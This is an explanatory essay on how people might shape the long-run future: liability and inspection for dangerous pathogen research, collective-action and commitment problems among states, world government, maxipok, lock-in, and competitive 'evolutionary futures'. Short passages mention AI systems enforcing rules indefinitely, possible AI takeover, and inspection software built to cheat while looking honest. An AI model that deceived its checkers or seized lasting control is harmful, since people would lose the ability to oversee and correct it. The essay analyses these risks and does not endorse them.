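# Changing incentives or aiming directly at good outcomes: institutions, intergovernmental bodies and world government in thinking about the long-run future

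## Three ways to influence the long-run future

Researchers in philosophy, economics and international relations ask what people alive now can do to make the far future go well, where "far" means at least centuries and sometimes millions of years. They disagree about which outcomes matter most and where to intervene. The direct approach is to work on an outcome itself, such as preventing a particular catastrophe, while taking everyone else's behaviour as given. The incentive approach is to change what other people, firms and governments gain or lose by their choices, so that they act better for their own reasons. Such changes range from a clause in an insurance law to a world government.

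### Preventing an engineered pandemic

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) starts from a dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu, which often kills the people who catch it. In 2012 several research groups made strains that could pass through the air between mammals. Supporters of the experiments expected better surveillance and vaccines. Opponents feared an escape from a laboratory, or that somebody would use the findings to do harm, and the US government eventually suspended public funding for such work. Suppose a donor wants to make sure that no engineered virus ever sets off a pandemic.

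She could pay for countermeasures, such as a vaccine that works against many strains, a drug, or better air filters for buildings. She would mostly need scientific skill, money and luck. The laboratories and governments would not have to change what they do, provided somebody will make and distribute the countermeasure.

She could instead press for a law that makes laboratories pay for their accidents. In 2007 poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, in England, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. Prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show that a specific party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Economic theory predicts that people take too much risk when others bear it. Farquhar and his co-authors therefore want laboratories doing dangerous research to be liable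 for accidental harm even without negligence, and to have to buy insurance. Grant applications would include the premium, so that funders would weigh a project's scientific merit against its full cost to society. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge for it. This charge could also cover deliberate misuse of the results, for which a court might find nobody to hold liable.

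The insurance matters because a university has little reason to care about damages beyond what it can pay. But a global pandemic would cost more than any insurer or reinsurer could pay, so insurers have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues therefore accept that the law might have to cap liability, and say that regulators then become essential for the most extreme risks. A precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. Its latest version makes nuclear operators jointly responsible for more than $10 billion beyond their individual insurance, but they need not set that money aside in advance, which leaves the industry carrying a large uninsured risk. A smaller problem is that if premiums rise whenever a laboratory reports a near miss, laboratories will report fewer of them. Liability would also be useless after an accident that left no survivors.

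Or the donor could fund an international inspectorate, whose staff would visit laboratories in every member state and report what they find. It would fit most naturally under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, which has no formal arrangements for verification. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), an observer's reports from the talks in Geneva, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the 1990s but stopped in 2001. By the same account, the Convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. A working group has been trying to strengthen the Convention since the 2022 review conference. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions.

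CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegations had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of August 2026, with five working days left, on 7–11 December. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the hardest points still open. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful uses, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. Even with an agreement in December, an inspectorate would still be some way off, because much of the negotiation on verification was about which topics future discussions of it might cover.

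The three routes differ in whose conduct has to change. Countermeasures can work even if no laboratory becomes more careful. Liability works through the people who run and fund laboratories, and it needs a state with courts and a legislature. An inspectorate needs governments to let its inspectors in, and no court can force them to.

These approaches overlap, though. A cheap and effective vaccine protects people, and it also gives attackers less reason to use the virus. The Council on Strategic Risks, in an assessment excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, sees an implicit approach of "deterrence by denial" in the UK's 2023 biological security strategy. The phrase usually means discouraging attackers by making them unlikely to succeed. But a laboratory director who knows that a vaccine is available may spend less on drains. Economists call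 this moral hazard, and Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a catalogue of open questions for people who give great weight to the long-term future, includes how much to worry about it when preparing for disasters. The inspectorate route also includes direct work, since the Geneva talks cover help for states that suffer a biological attack as well as compliance and verification.

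### Incentives, institutions and ten states

An incentive is what an actor expects to gain or lose by making one choice rather than another. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures that shapes how people or states act, with or without a headquarters or police force. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day. They also watched one another. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, offers the scheme as an example of coordination that needed no outside power. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, is more cautious about such cases. National legislation had already given the Alanya cooperative authority over these matters, and a government could always have stepped in, whereas states have no government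 above them.

That absence matters most in a collective-action problem, where each actor does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. For example, ten states might each be able to pay into a shared system for detecting new diseases. Each contribution costs the contributing state 1 and gives each of the ten states, including the contributor, a benefit of 0.3. The contributor therefore loses 0.7 on its own contribution, even though that contribution is worth 3 to the group. If all ten contribute, each pays 1, receives 3, and comes out 2 ahead.

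| Other states that contribute | Result for a state that contributes | Result for a state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.7 |

In every row, a state does better by 0.7 if it stays out. A government that considers only its own payoff will therefore stay out whatever it expects the others to do. If all ten governments reason this way, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 2, even if none of them is stupid or malicious. A government that keeps its money while the other nine pay is free riding, and it gets the largest payoff in the table.

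The numbers are one case of Barrett's model, a prisoners' dilemma with many players. If *z* states contribute, each contributor receives −*c* + *dz* and each non-contributor receives *bz*; here *c* is 1, and *b* and *d* are both 0.3. The model treats all states as alike, though Barrett says they are not. A very large country might gain more than 1 from its own contribution, and so contribute even if no other state did. Some international problems are also not prisoners' dilemmas. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* sets aside coordination games, where every party wants to do what the others are doing. If ten health ministries need a common format for reporting outbreaks, each has reason to use the format the rest have chosen, so the problem is mostly solved once they settle on one.

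Much of disease control is of the harder kind. A country that makes its laboratories pay for their risks makes its own research more expensive, while the added safety benefits everyone a pandemic might have reached. *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods*, a short profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes many of the world's biggest problems in these terms. It gives the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of an attempted remedy that is underfunded and weakly enforced.

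A commitment problem, by contrast, can arise between just two parties. It occurs when an actor cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once keeping it is no longer in its interest. Suppose one government offers vaccine technology now in return for another's promise to admit inspectors next year. Once the second government has the technology, it has nothing to gain from the inspections. The first government can foresee this and may never make the offer, although both would have gained from the exchange. Companies avoid this problem by signing contracts that national courts enforce. Assadi observes that no one can bind a sovereign state in that way, and counts this among the significant causes of war.

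Both problems arise in any treaty meant to supply something that everyone shares. Barrett points out that a state need not sign a treaty, and that if it does sign, often nobody can force it to comply. Harstad (2024) adds in *On International Cooperation* that a government decides about membership at the outset but about compliance every day. A government that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. States can sometimes write a self-enforcing agreement, which every party prefers to join and keep even though no higher authority compels it. How far such agreements solve the ten-state problem is a separate empirical question.

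### From treaty to world state

International institutions differ in how much they can do to a member that will not cooperate. A bare treaty is the weakest, since it is only a set of promises, perhaps with an annual meeting. An intergovernmental body is stronger because states give it staff, a budget and certain powers, but it has no force of its own. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power, can withhold that help from a government it believes is working on a bomb, but it cannot send troops. A world federation would be stronger still, with a central government that enforced its own laws while member states kept other powers for themselves. A unitary world state would be the strongest, and its regional authorities would hold only the powers that the centre chose to give them.

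The dividing line on this scale comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits, which is why a province can have its own police without being a state in Weber's sense. Assadi applies this test to the whole world. Global organisations would become a world government, whatever they were called, if they could enforce their decisions directly instead of relying on incentives and weak penalties. A global federation and a unitary world state would both qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term, singleton, covers any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, including a world government.

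Between 1781 and 1789, the United States was governed under the Articles of Confederation, with a weak centre and strong member states. Assadi finds it unclear whether it counted as one state or many under Weber's definition. A worldwide confederation of the same type would be just as hard to classify. This matters in practice because many proposals for stronger global bodies would produce roughly that degree of centralisation.

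### Catastrophe and lock-in

People who work on the far future judge these arrangements largely by their effect on two dangers. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The definition, which goes back to Bostrom, includes a worldwide tyranny that never ended, even if billions of people lived under it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

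Lock-in means fixing a set of values or institutions for so long that later people cannot change it. People have long hoped to found something permanent. John Adams wrote in 1787 that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years, and that if they set out wrong, they could return to the right path only by accident. Lock-in has usually failed because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi describes technologies that could weaken this check. Treatments that stopped ageing would let the same leaders stay in power indefinitely. AI systems able to do nearly all human work could take over enforcing rules. They need not age, and if their goals drifted, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state.

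Lock-in can be good if it fixes a good rule in place, but whoever chooses the rule may be wrong about something important. No later generation could undo either extinction or a bad lock-in, and for someone who counts the people of the next million years, that permanence outweighs almost everything else about the two outcomes. Institutions are hard to design because reducing one danger can increase the other. An authority strong enough to shut any laboratory on Earth might well prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also be so strong that nobody could ever remove it. Convergence Analysis lists as open questions whether moves towards world government would raise the risk of lasting totalitarianism and whether they would lower other risks.

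Defenders of the direct approach work on particular catastrophes, where they can at least tell whether they are making progress. Those who prefer to change incentives often worry that competition could lead to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, one that almost no one would have chosen. Others think we don't know what later people will need, and would rather leave them good rules than particular results. Some would stop at intergovernmental bodies, while others think only a world government would be enough. Opponents of world government fear tyranny more than disorder, and may prefer a polycentric order, in which many independent authorities govern and adjust to one another. Most researchers combine approaches and argue about the emphasis. Farquhar and colleagues want prices on risky research and regulators for the extreme cases. Convergence Analysis asks where people should work on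 a spectrum from narrow to broad efforts, which is close to the philosopher Nick Beckstead's distinction between targeted and broad work. 80,000 Hours thinks a society better at providing public goods in general might make progress on many problems at once, but ranks the subject below its top priorities because it knows of fewer good openings there.

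## The case for aiming directly at good outcomes

### Targeted work and a rule of thumb

The distinction between targeted and broad work comes from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that the general course humanity's descendants follow over the coming millions or billions of years matters most. A targeted attempt to improve that course aims at a specific effect, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad attempt, such as better education for talented young people, relies on good effects spreading in ways nobody can foresee. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in between. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he described the choice as between addressing specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's general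 capacity to deal with whatever comes. He did not know where on the spectrum the best opportunities lay, and thought nobody else did either.

"Targeted" and "direct" differ slightly in meaning. An inspectorate for biological weapons would be targeted, since it concerns one danger, but it would work indirectly, by changing governments' incentives. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, distinguishes the number of steps between an action and its effect from the number of routes by which the action could produce that effect. Bed nets protect people by one route in three steps: somebody distributes the net, somebody hangs it up, and it keeps the mosquitoes off. Promoting peace might lower the risk of catastrophe by countless routes, each with many steps. People who favour the direct approach mostly want few steps, and usually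 few routes as well.

People who aim directly at good outcomes usually try to prevent existential catastrophe. Their reason comes from Bostrom, who argued that the expected loss from such a catastrophe is so large that avoiding one should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the future is worth some very large amount when humanity avoids catastrophe, and about nothing otherwise, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds one per cent of that amount to the future's expected value. Beckstead adds that reducing the risk makes sense even if we know very little about what the far future will be like.

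But Maxipok does not specify a method. Someone could follow it by paying for vaccines or by campaigning for a world government, so the preference for direct methods needs separate arguments.

### Working on the danger itself

When few steps separate the work from the result, people can check each step. An engineer can measure how much virus an air filter removes, and a building manager can count the filters. It would be much harder to find out whether a redesigned health ministry had prevented a pandemic forty years later, because so much else would have changed.

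A small group can also buy filters without first persuading a legislature. Beckstead observes that markets, governments and philanthropists have little incentive to deal with existential risks. If he is right, there is probably still some cheap and useful work for anyone willing to fund it. A supporter of the incentive approach would ask why nobody else is doing that work. The donor can answer that changing everyone's incentives might take decades, while she could install the filters this year.

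Speed matters more if the danger is close. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. If somebody could release an engineered virus before the convention gets one, a vaccine programme might be the only defence ready in time.

Institutional reform is also crowded. According to EA Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much money as narrow work, so even people who disagree somewhat about their merits should favour narrow work. The ratio may exaggerate how crowded broad work is, because most of the money spent on schools, for instance, goes to projects that nobody chose for their effect on the far future. A donor who did choose that way might find plenty of neglected broad work.

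Another attraction of aiming directly at good outcomes is that the work can be completed. Scientists who finish a vaccine can move on to something else, whereas an institution needs money and supervision for as long as it exists. How much this matters depends on how many good ways there are to improve the far future, a question Greaves and Tarsney leave open in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. There may be so few that society could largely use them up, or so many that they would still determine the value of nearly every choice decades from now. Planning around a list of tasks to complete makes more sense if there are few.

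### The search for large asteroids

Defenders of the direct approach have their best figures for asteroid detection. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), date the start of NASA's Spaceguard Survey to 1996. According to the trade magazine ECN (2011), Congress set NASA a target in 1998 of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across. By December 2011 astronomers had found 93 per cent and called the survey complete.

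The asteroids that could cause extinction are larger still, at least 10 kilometres across. In the Big Think essay *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future*, MacAskill (2022) says that astronomers have found more than 98 per cent of these and that none is an imminent threat. The survey lowered the estimated chance of such an impact from about 1 in 200 million per year to less than 1 in 15 billion. The estimate fell because NASA found out where nearly all the big asteroids were going, not because it moved any. If one had been heading for Earth, people would have had time to try to deflect it and to stockpile food.

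Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much spending on asteroid detection reduces the risk of extinction. They assume that a 10-kilometre asteroid would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction if it hit, and that a warning would let people reduce the extinction risk by 5 per cent. They put the chance of an impact by an asteroid not yet found at 1 in 150 million over the next hundred years. Multiplying these three figures gives a cut in extinction risk of about 1 in 300 billion. They take the remaining search to cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 spent reduces the risk by roughly 0.3 parts in a billion billion.

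Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people would live if humanity survived. The paper's main estimate is 10²⁴, which assumes some chance that people or digital minds will live beyond Earth. Its most restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, or ten billion people a century for a million years. The table shows the expected number of additional lives for each $100.

| Work | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
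|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining 10 km asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

For comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future. On the restricted estimate, the original survey was about twice as good as bed nets, but finishing the search would be about 800 times worse than bed nets. On the main estimate, NASA should clearly continue the search. Even here, people have to decide how big the future is before they can say whether to continue the search.

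The cost is also uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill put it at $71 million by 2012, while MacAskill's later essay mentions a few hundred million. At $300 million, the survey's figure in the last column would fall to about 0.012, half as good as bed nets. The comparison would have the same result with the larger futures.

The pandemic figures are much shakier than the asteroid ones. They rest on an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the next century. A 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and Greaves and MacAskill averaged only the two methods that gave the lower estimates. Astronomers can compare the asteroids they have found with an estimate of how many exist, but nobody can do that for viruses that haven't been made yet. In addition, the proposed $250 billion would go to health systems in general,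 which is hardly targeted work. Asteroids may therefore make the direct approach look easier to assess than it usually is.

Congress ordered the search and a public agency carried it out, so this was not the work of a small group acting without a government. The search didn't require a treaty, because one country could afford to do it for everyone. The disease-detection network of ten states is a harder problem, since no state would get back as much as it paid in.

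In December 2005, before the first search was complete, Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the objects larger than 140 metres as well, according to SciTechDaily. Almost twenty years later, NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) listed 11,373 of these, with an estimated 14,000 still to find. (For objects over 1 kilometre, the figures were 874 and about 50.) A new infrared telescope should speed up the search. NASA committed to developing it for $1.2 billion and launching it by June 2028, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The project also depends on politics. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by a quarter, and that Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. Someone who cared only about extinction could have moved on once astronomers had found the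 largest asteroids, but NASA answers to people with other concerns.

### Would anyone have picked the right target?

People in earlier centuries would mostly have picked the wrong one. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made this point in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), his book with Bernard Williams, by asking whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb, and whether anyone can foresee the next century's technology.

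The EA Forum collects several later versions. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. He knows nothing useful about designing telephones, so he would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the design to people who will know more. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific issue, but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were worth promoting. Gwern Branwen describes an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the destruction of humanity and so spends his life studying the Devil.

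Ord replies that the comparison may mislead. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work should achieve far more now than it could have then. Beckstead's telephone example also may not apply to catastrophes that could happen soon. The reader of 1500 could leave the telephone to later people, but people in 2140 would be too late to prevent a catastrophe in 2040, however well informed they were, and might never exist if it happened. Working on a present danger also requires looking only a few decades ahead. For dangers that do not exist yet, Smart's question remains as hard as ever, and building general capacity seems the better approach.

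Branwen's example is harder to dismiss, because the man studying the Devil also thought he had identified the danger. Asteroid hunters can at least point to orbits that other astronomers can check. People who worry about engineered pandemics can point to experiments like those on H5N1, though it takes a good deal of judgement to get from those experiments to extinction. The people in the historical examples are imaginary. The examples make it plausible that broad work has done better in the past, but nobody has compared how real broad and targeted efforts from 1500 or 1800 turned out.

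### Spreading good values

Another direct strategy, which requires less foresight about particular dangers, is to spread good values in the hope that people who hold them will act well in situations nobody has predicted. It is direct because it aims at an outcome, a future whose people care about the right things, without changing existing rewards and penalties. Beckstead thinks that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by some small fraction, partly by lowering existential risk and partly through lasting changes in social norms and politics.

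Beckstead's argument gives a reason to expect values to outlast rules. He starts from the presumption that future people will be able to fix the problems that exist in their time. They can repeal a bad law, for example, but if their values have changed, they may not see anything that needs fixing. He doubts that the far future will inherit many present institutions exactly as they are. But parts of Christian morality still influence the world almost two thousand years after Paul wrote his letters, although the empire he lived in is long gone. Beckstead thinks history could easily have produced a dominant religion with somewhat different morals.

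This suggests, but does not show, that values generally last longer. Beckstead's other main example of a lasting change is the US Constitution, which is a set of rules, and he includes political systems among the things that may persist. Many moral teachings must also have died with their last followers, and they come to mind less readily than Christianity does.

Value-spreading also gives up most of the advantages of targeted work. Beckstead says that no one could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, and he expects promising work of this kind to be highly indirect, such as improving education or children's moral upbringing. A teacher cannot check her effect a thousand years later, and her work is never finished. She may be mistaken about what is good, or her pupils may lose out to competitors with fewer scruples.

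The strategy looks more promising if lock-in is near. Besides the enforcement of rules by AI systems, MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), describe another possible route to lock-in, in which the first groups to settle other star systems might be able to hold them against much stronger attackers. The values of whoever was in charge then could last as long as the arrangement did. Slightly increasing the share of people with better moral views beforehand might slightly improve everything that followed. Because MacAskill and Assadi don't assume that anyone already has the right values, they recommend widespread moral reflection and discussion before decisions that could lock values in.

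### Is avoiding catastrophe too narrow an aim?

None of this fits easily under maxipok, since slightly better values need not prevent any catastrophe. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill (2025) argued that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. People who try to help the future mostly focus on survival, and he thinks they should perhaps focus on flourishing instead. His essay series *Better Futures* includes discussions of space governance, rights for AI systems and collective decision-making.

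The 2026 paper with Assadi makes the criticism precise. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Write *P*₀ and *K*₀ for the case where someone wastes their time or money, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ for the case where they take some action. The value of the action is then

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, which maxipok leaves out, is the gain from making a surviving future better.

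To show how this could go wrong, the authors imagine that small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If *K*₀ is 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the world loses 4. A follower of maxipok would still support the government. With these numbers it would be worth having only if it removed more than five percentage points of risk. (The figures are invented, and whether a real world government would do anything like this is a separate matter.)

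Maxipok would remain a good guide if almost all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons to believe it.

One objection is that any decent civilisation might keep improving until it came close to the best. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care. Another objection is that value might have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it. But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, so some futures could still be far worse than others. The last is that the best use of resources might be so much better than nearly all others that a future without it would be worth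 almost nothing by comparison. They are undecided about this one. Even if it is true, different groups could divide space between them, and the total value would depend on how much went to groups that used it well.

A defender might also say that only extinction has permanent effects. The authors answer that lock-in would be permanent too and is at least as likely this century as extinction.

Still, Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives bad results. MacAskill and Assadi reject the stricter claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. Somebody could agree with them and still think maxipok gives better advice than any other rule as short. Rival governments can agree that nobody should end the world, even if they disagree about what to do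 with it afterwards. And if most bad lock-ins would destroy nine-tenths or more of the future's potential value, they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Much of the practical disagreement depends on how many would be that bad, which is hard to say.

The authors propose replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. They suggest a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and clauses that would require states to reauthorise major treaties. They also want power over advanced AI spread widely enough that no single country or company predominates. Most of these proposals are rules under which other people would make decisions, so once the aim is wider than survival, much of the work they recommend is institutional.

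## The argument from competition for changing incentives

People with good values can lose control of the future to rivals who spend less on acting well. Suppose 99 per cent of the world's wealth belongs to people who spend part of their income on art, the sick and time with their children, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent belongs to people who reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent. Even if nobody's values change, each group owns half after about 470 years, and the reinvestors own more than 99 per cent after a thousand years.

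These figures are invented and depend on the majority never copying or restraining the minority, but they show why some researchers doubt that spreading good values is enough. If a teacher won over nine in ten of the reinvestors at the start, the remaining tenth would still own half of everything after about 710 years. A tax that lowered both groups' growth to the same rate would keep their shares where they began, whatever either group believed.

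### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to intelligent life as a whole. He described futures in which evolution keeps producing complexity and intelligence but gradually eliminates everything we care about, although people sometimes assume that it leads to beings that are both more complex and more worthwhile. In one future, minds running on computers hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody is conscious. In another, play and art disappear because they use more resources than they bring in.

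He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of beings multiply fastest. A worldwide subsidy for music, for example, might let musicians keep up with people who do nothing but work. If only one country paid it, that country might fall behind the others.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, brought similar ideas to many more readers in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He takes the name Moloch from the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for situations in which everyone's sensible choices leave everyone worse off. In one example, rats reach an island full of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food is short. Then a sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and fewer of its members starve. After some generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. In another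 example, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would put him out of business.

Alexander also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys for fear of the others. This problem differs from the one on the island because the citizens could all stop on the same day and nobody would want to start again. An agreement among the rats would need permanent policing, since any sect that broke it would gain.

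In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi summarises what Alexander thinks has kept such traps from ruining everything. People have had resources to spare, and physical limits, such as workers' need for sleep, have restrained even ruthless competitors. Companies and politicians also compete partly by giving customers and voters what they want. Finally, people coordinate. Alexander expects technology to weaken all of these except coordination; robots, for example, don't need rest.

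### The spread of farming

In Assadi's more exact version of the worry, an evolutionary future must differ persistently and significantly from the one the most powerful actors would have produced if they could have chosen beforehand. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't qualify, because the parties still chose it. Extinction doesn't qualify either, even if a collective-action problem caused it.

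The word "beforehand" is important. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that people living in such a future would probably find it reasonable, since many arrangements work better when the people in them like them. Workers who had evolved to love only work would approve of their world, but it would still be an evolutionary future if their ancestors would have rejected it.

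His historical example is farming, which produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win territorial fights with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers had worse diets and more disease. The geographer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Even a band that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming.

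Assadi claims only that this account is plausible. He told Hear This Idea that there are no memoirs from the period in which people explain that they never wanted to be farmers. He also allows that farming may have been better, in which case the process led to something people would have chosen anyway.

How good the result looks depends largely on when one judges it. The first few thousand years look bad, but farming societies also produced cities, writing and modern medicine, and Assadi himself points out that most people today are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly everyone before them. The example is fairly good evidence that competition can determine how almost everyone lives, but much weaker evidence that the results stay bad.

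### Digital minds and space settlement

Something similar could happen again, and Assadi describes two ways in which the effects might last. If technology stopped improving, whichever practices were most competitive at that point could remain dominant indefinitely, because no new industrial revolution would displace them. Alternatively, competition could change what powerful actors want. Even if their descendants later gained full control of events, they would choose a different future from the one their ancestors wanted.

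Digital minds could change in this way very quickly, because anyone running them could copy and edit them like other software. The minds that did their jobs best would probably have the most copies. They might concentrate for longer, enjoy their work more or be more afraid of doing it badly. Interests with no economic value could disappear.

Assadi's other example is a race to settle space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the first group to reach a region may have a lasting advantage there. Settlers who stopped to build concert halls would claim less territory than settlers who turned everything they found into more ships. Eventually, most of the universe might belong to beings whose main goal was to make more of themselves. Assadi admits that both scenarios are highly speculative.

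### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi discusses three conditions, any one of which might stop competition from determining the future. One is a world government, formed by consent or conquest, which could ban practices that bring a short-term advantage but lead to a world nobody wants. It might not use this power, and it would also have to survive. If it broke up into competing states after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable. Some competition would also continue inside it, since rulers have to keep generals and officials loyal.

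Strong multilateral coordination could do the same job without a central authority, as it did on a small scale among the fishers of Alanya. States often fail to reach bargains because their leaders misjudge the situation. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had known they were starting a total war. He also suggests that AI assistants might help future leaders negotiate better. Governments also hide their strength, because revealing it can weaken them. New cryptographic methods might let a government prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else about them.

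Commitment problems are harder to solve, since a country that gained most of a disputed territory in a settlement could use its new resources to demand the rest. Deposits that a government forfeits if it cheats might help. A more speculative proposal is for rivals to jointly build robots that would enforce their agreement.

A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it could be to trust a jointly built machine. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that cheated but looked honest to expert judges. The winner's program changed how much data the system analysed, so that an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a nuclear weapon. A government could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because if those systems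 resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard to read as a human brain.

Coordination would also be easier if people wanted the same things. Better social science might settle some political disputes, and people who thought longer about morality might come to agree. Assadi considers such agreement possible but does not predict it.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. If a community could hold its territory against much stronger rivals, it could ignore them and live as it liked. The people of the Andaman Islands may have been in this position until farmers had ships that could reach them. Space might eventually offer similar protection, since in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A patient group could compete ruthlessly until it was safe and only then pursue what it valued.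 But it would have to keep those values throughout the competition and be willing to give up a great deal in the meantime.

### A lower bound on the probability

Let *W* stand for a world government, *C* for strong multilateral coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage. Assadi's formula is

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *W*) × P(no *C*, given no *W*) × P(no *D*, given no *W* and no *C*).

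Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that no world government forms, a 0.6 chance that strong coordination also fails if there is no world government, and a 0.7 chance that defence has no strong advantage if there is neither. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second and third probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions may be related. For example, a world that failed to form a government might also be unusually bad at making treaties.

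The result is a lower bound because an evolutionary future could still happen even if one of the conditions held. A world government might decide to let competition continue, for instance. But the formula is correct only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. If it were only 80 per cent likely in that case, the bound would fall from 0.21 to about 0.17. The calculation also leaves out the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. If that chance were 10 per cent, the bound would fall from 0.21 to about 0.19.

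Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. The table shows the effect of several sets of invented figures, beginning with the example above.

| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

He concludes that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one condition will hold. This follows from the formula, but it is less demanding than it sounds. The person in the last row is only 80 per cent confident at each step, and her bound is still below 1 per cent. (Few people would give a world government an 80 per cent chance, of course.)

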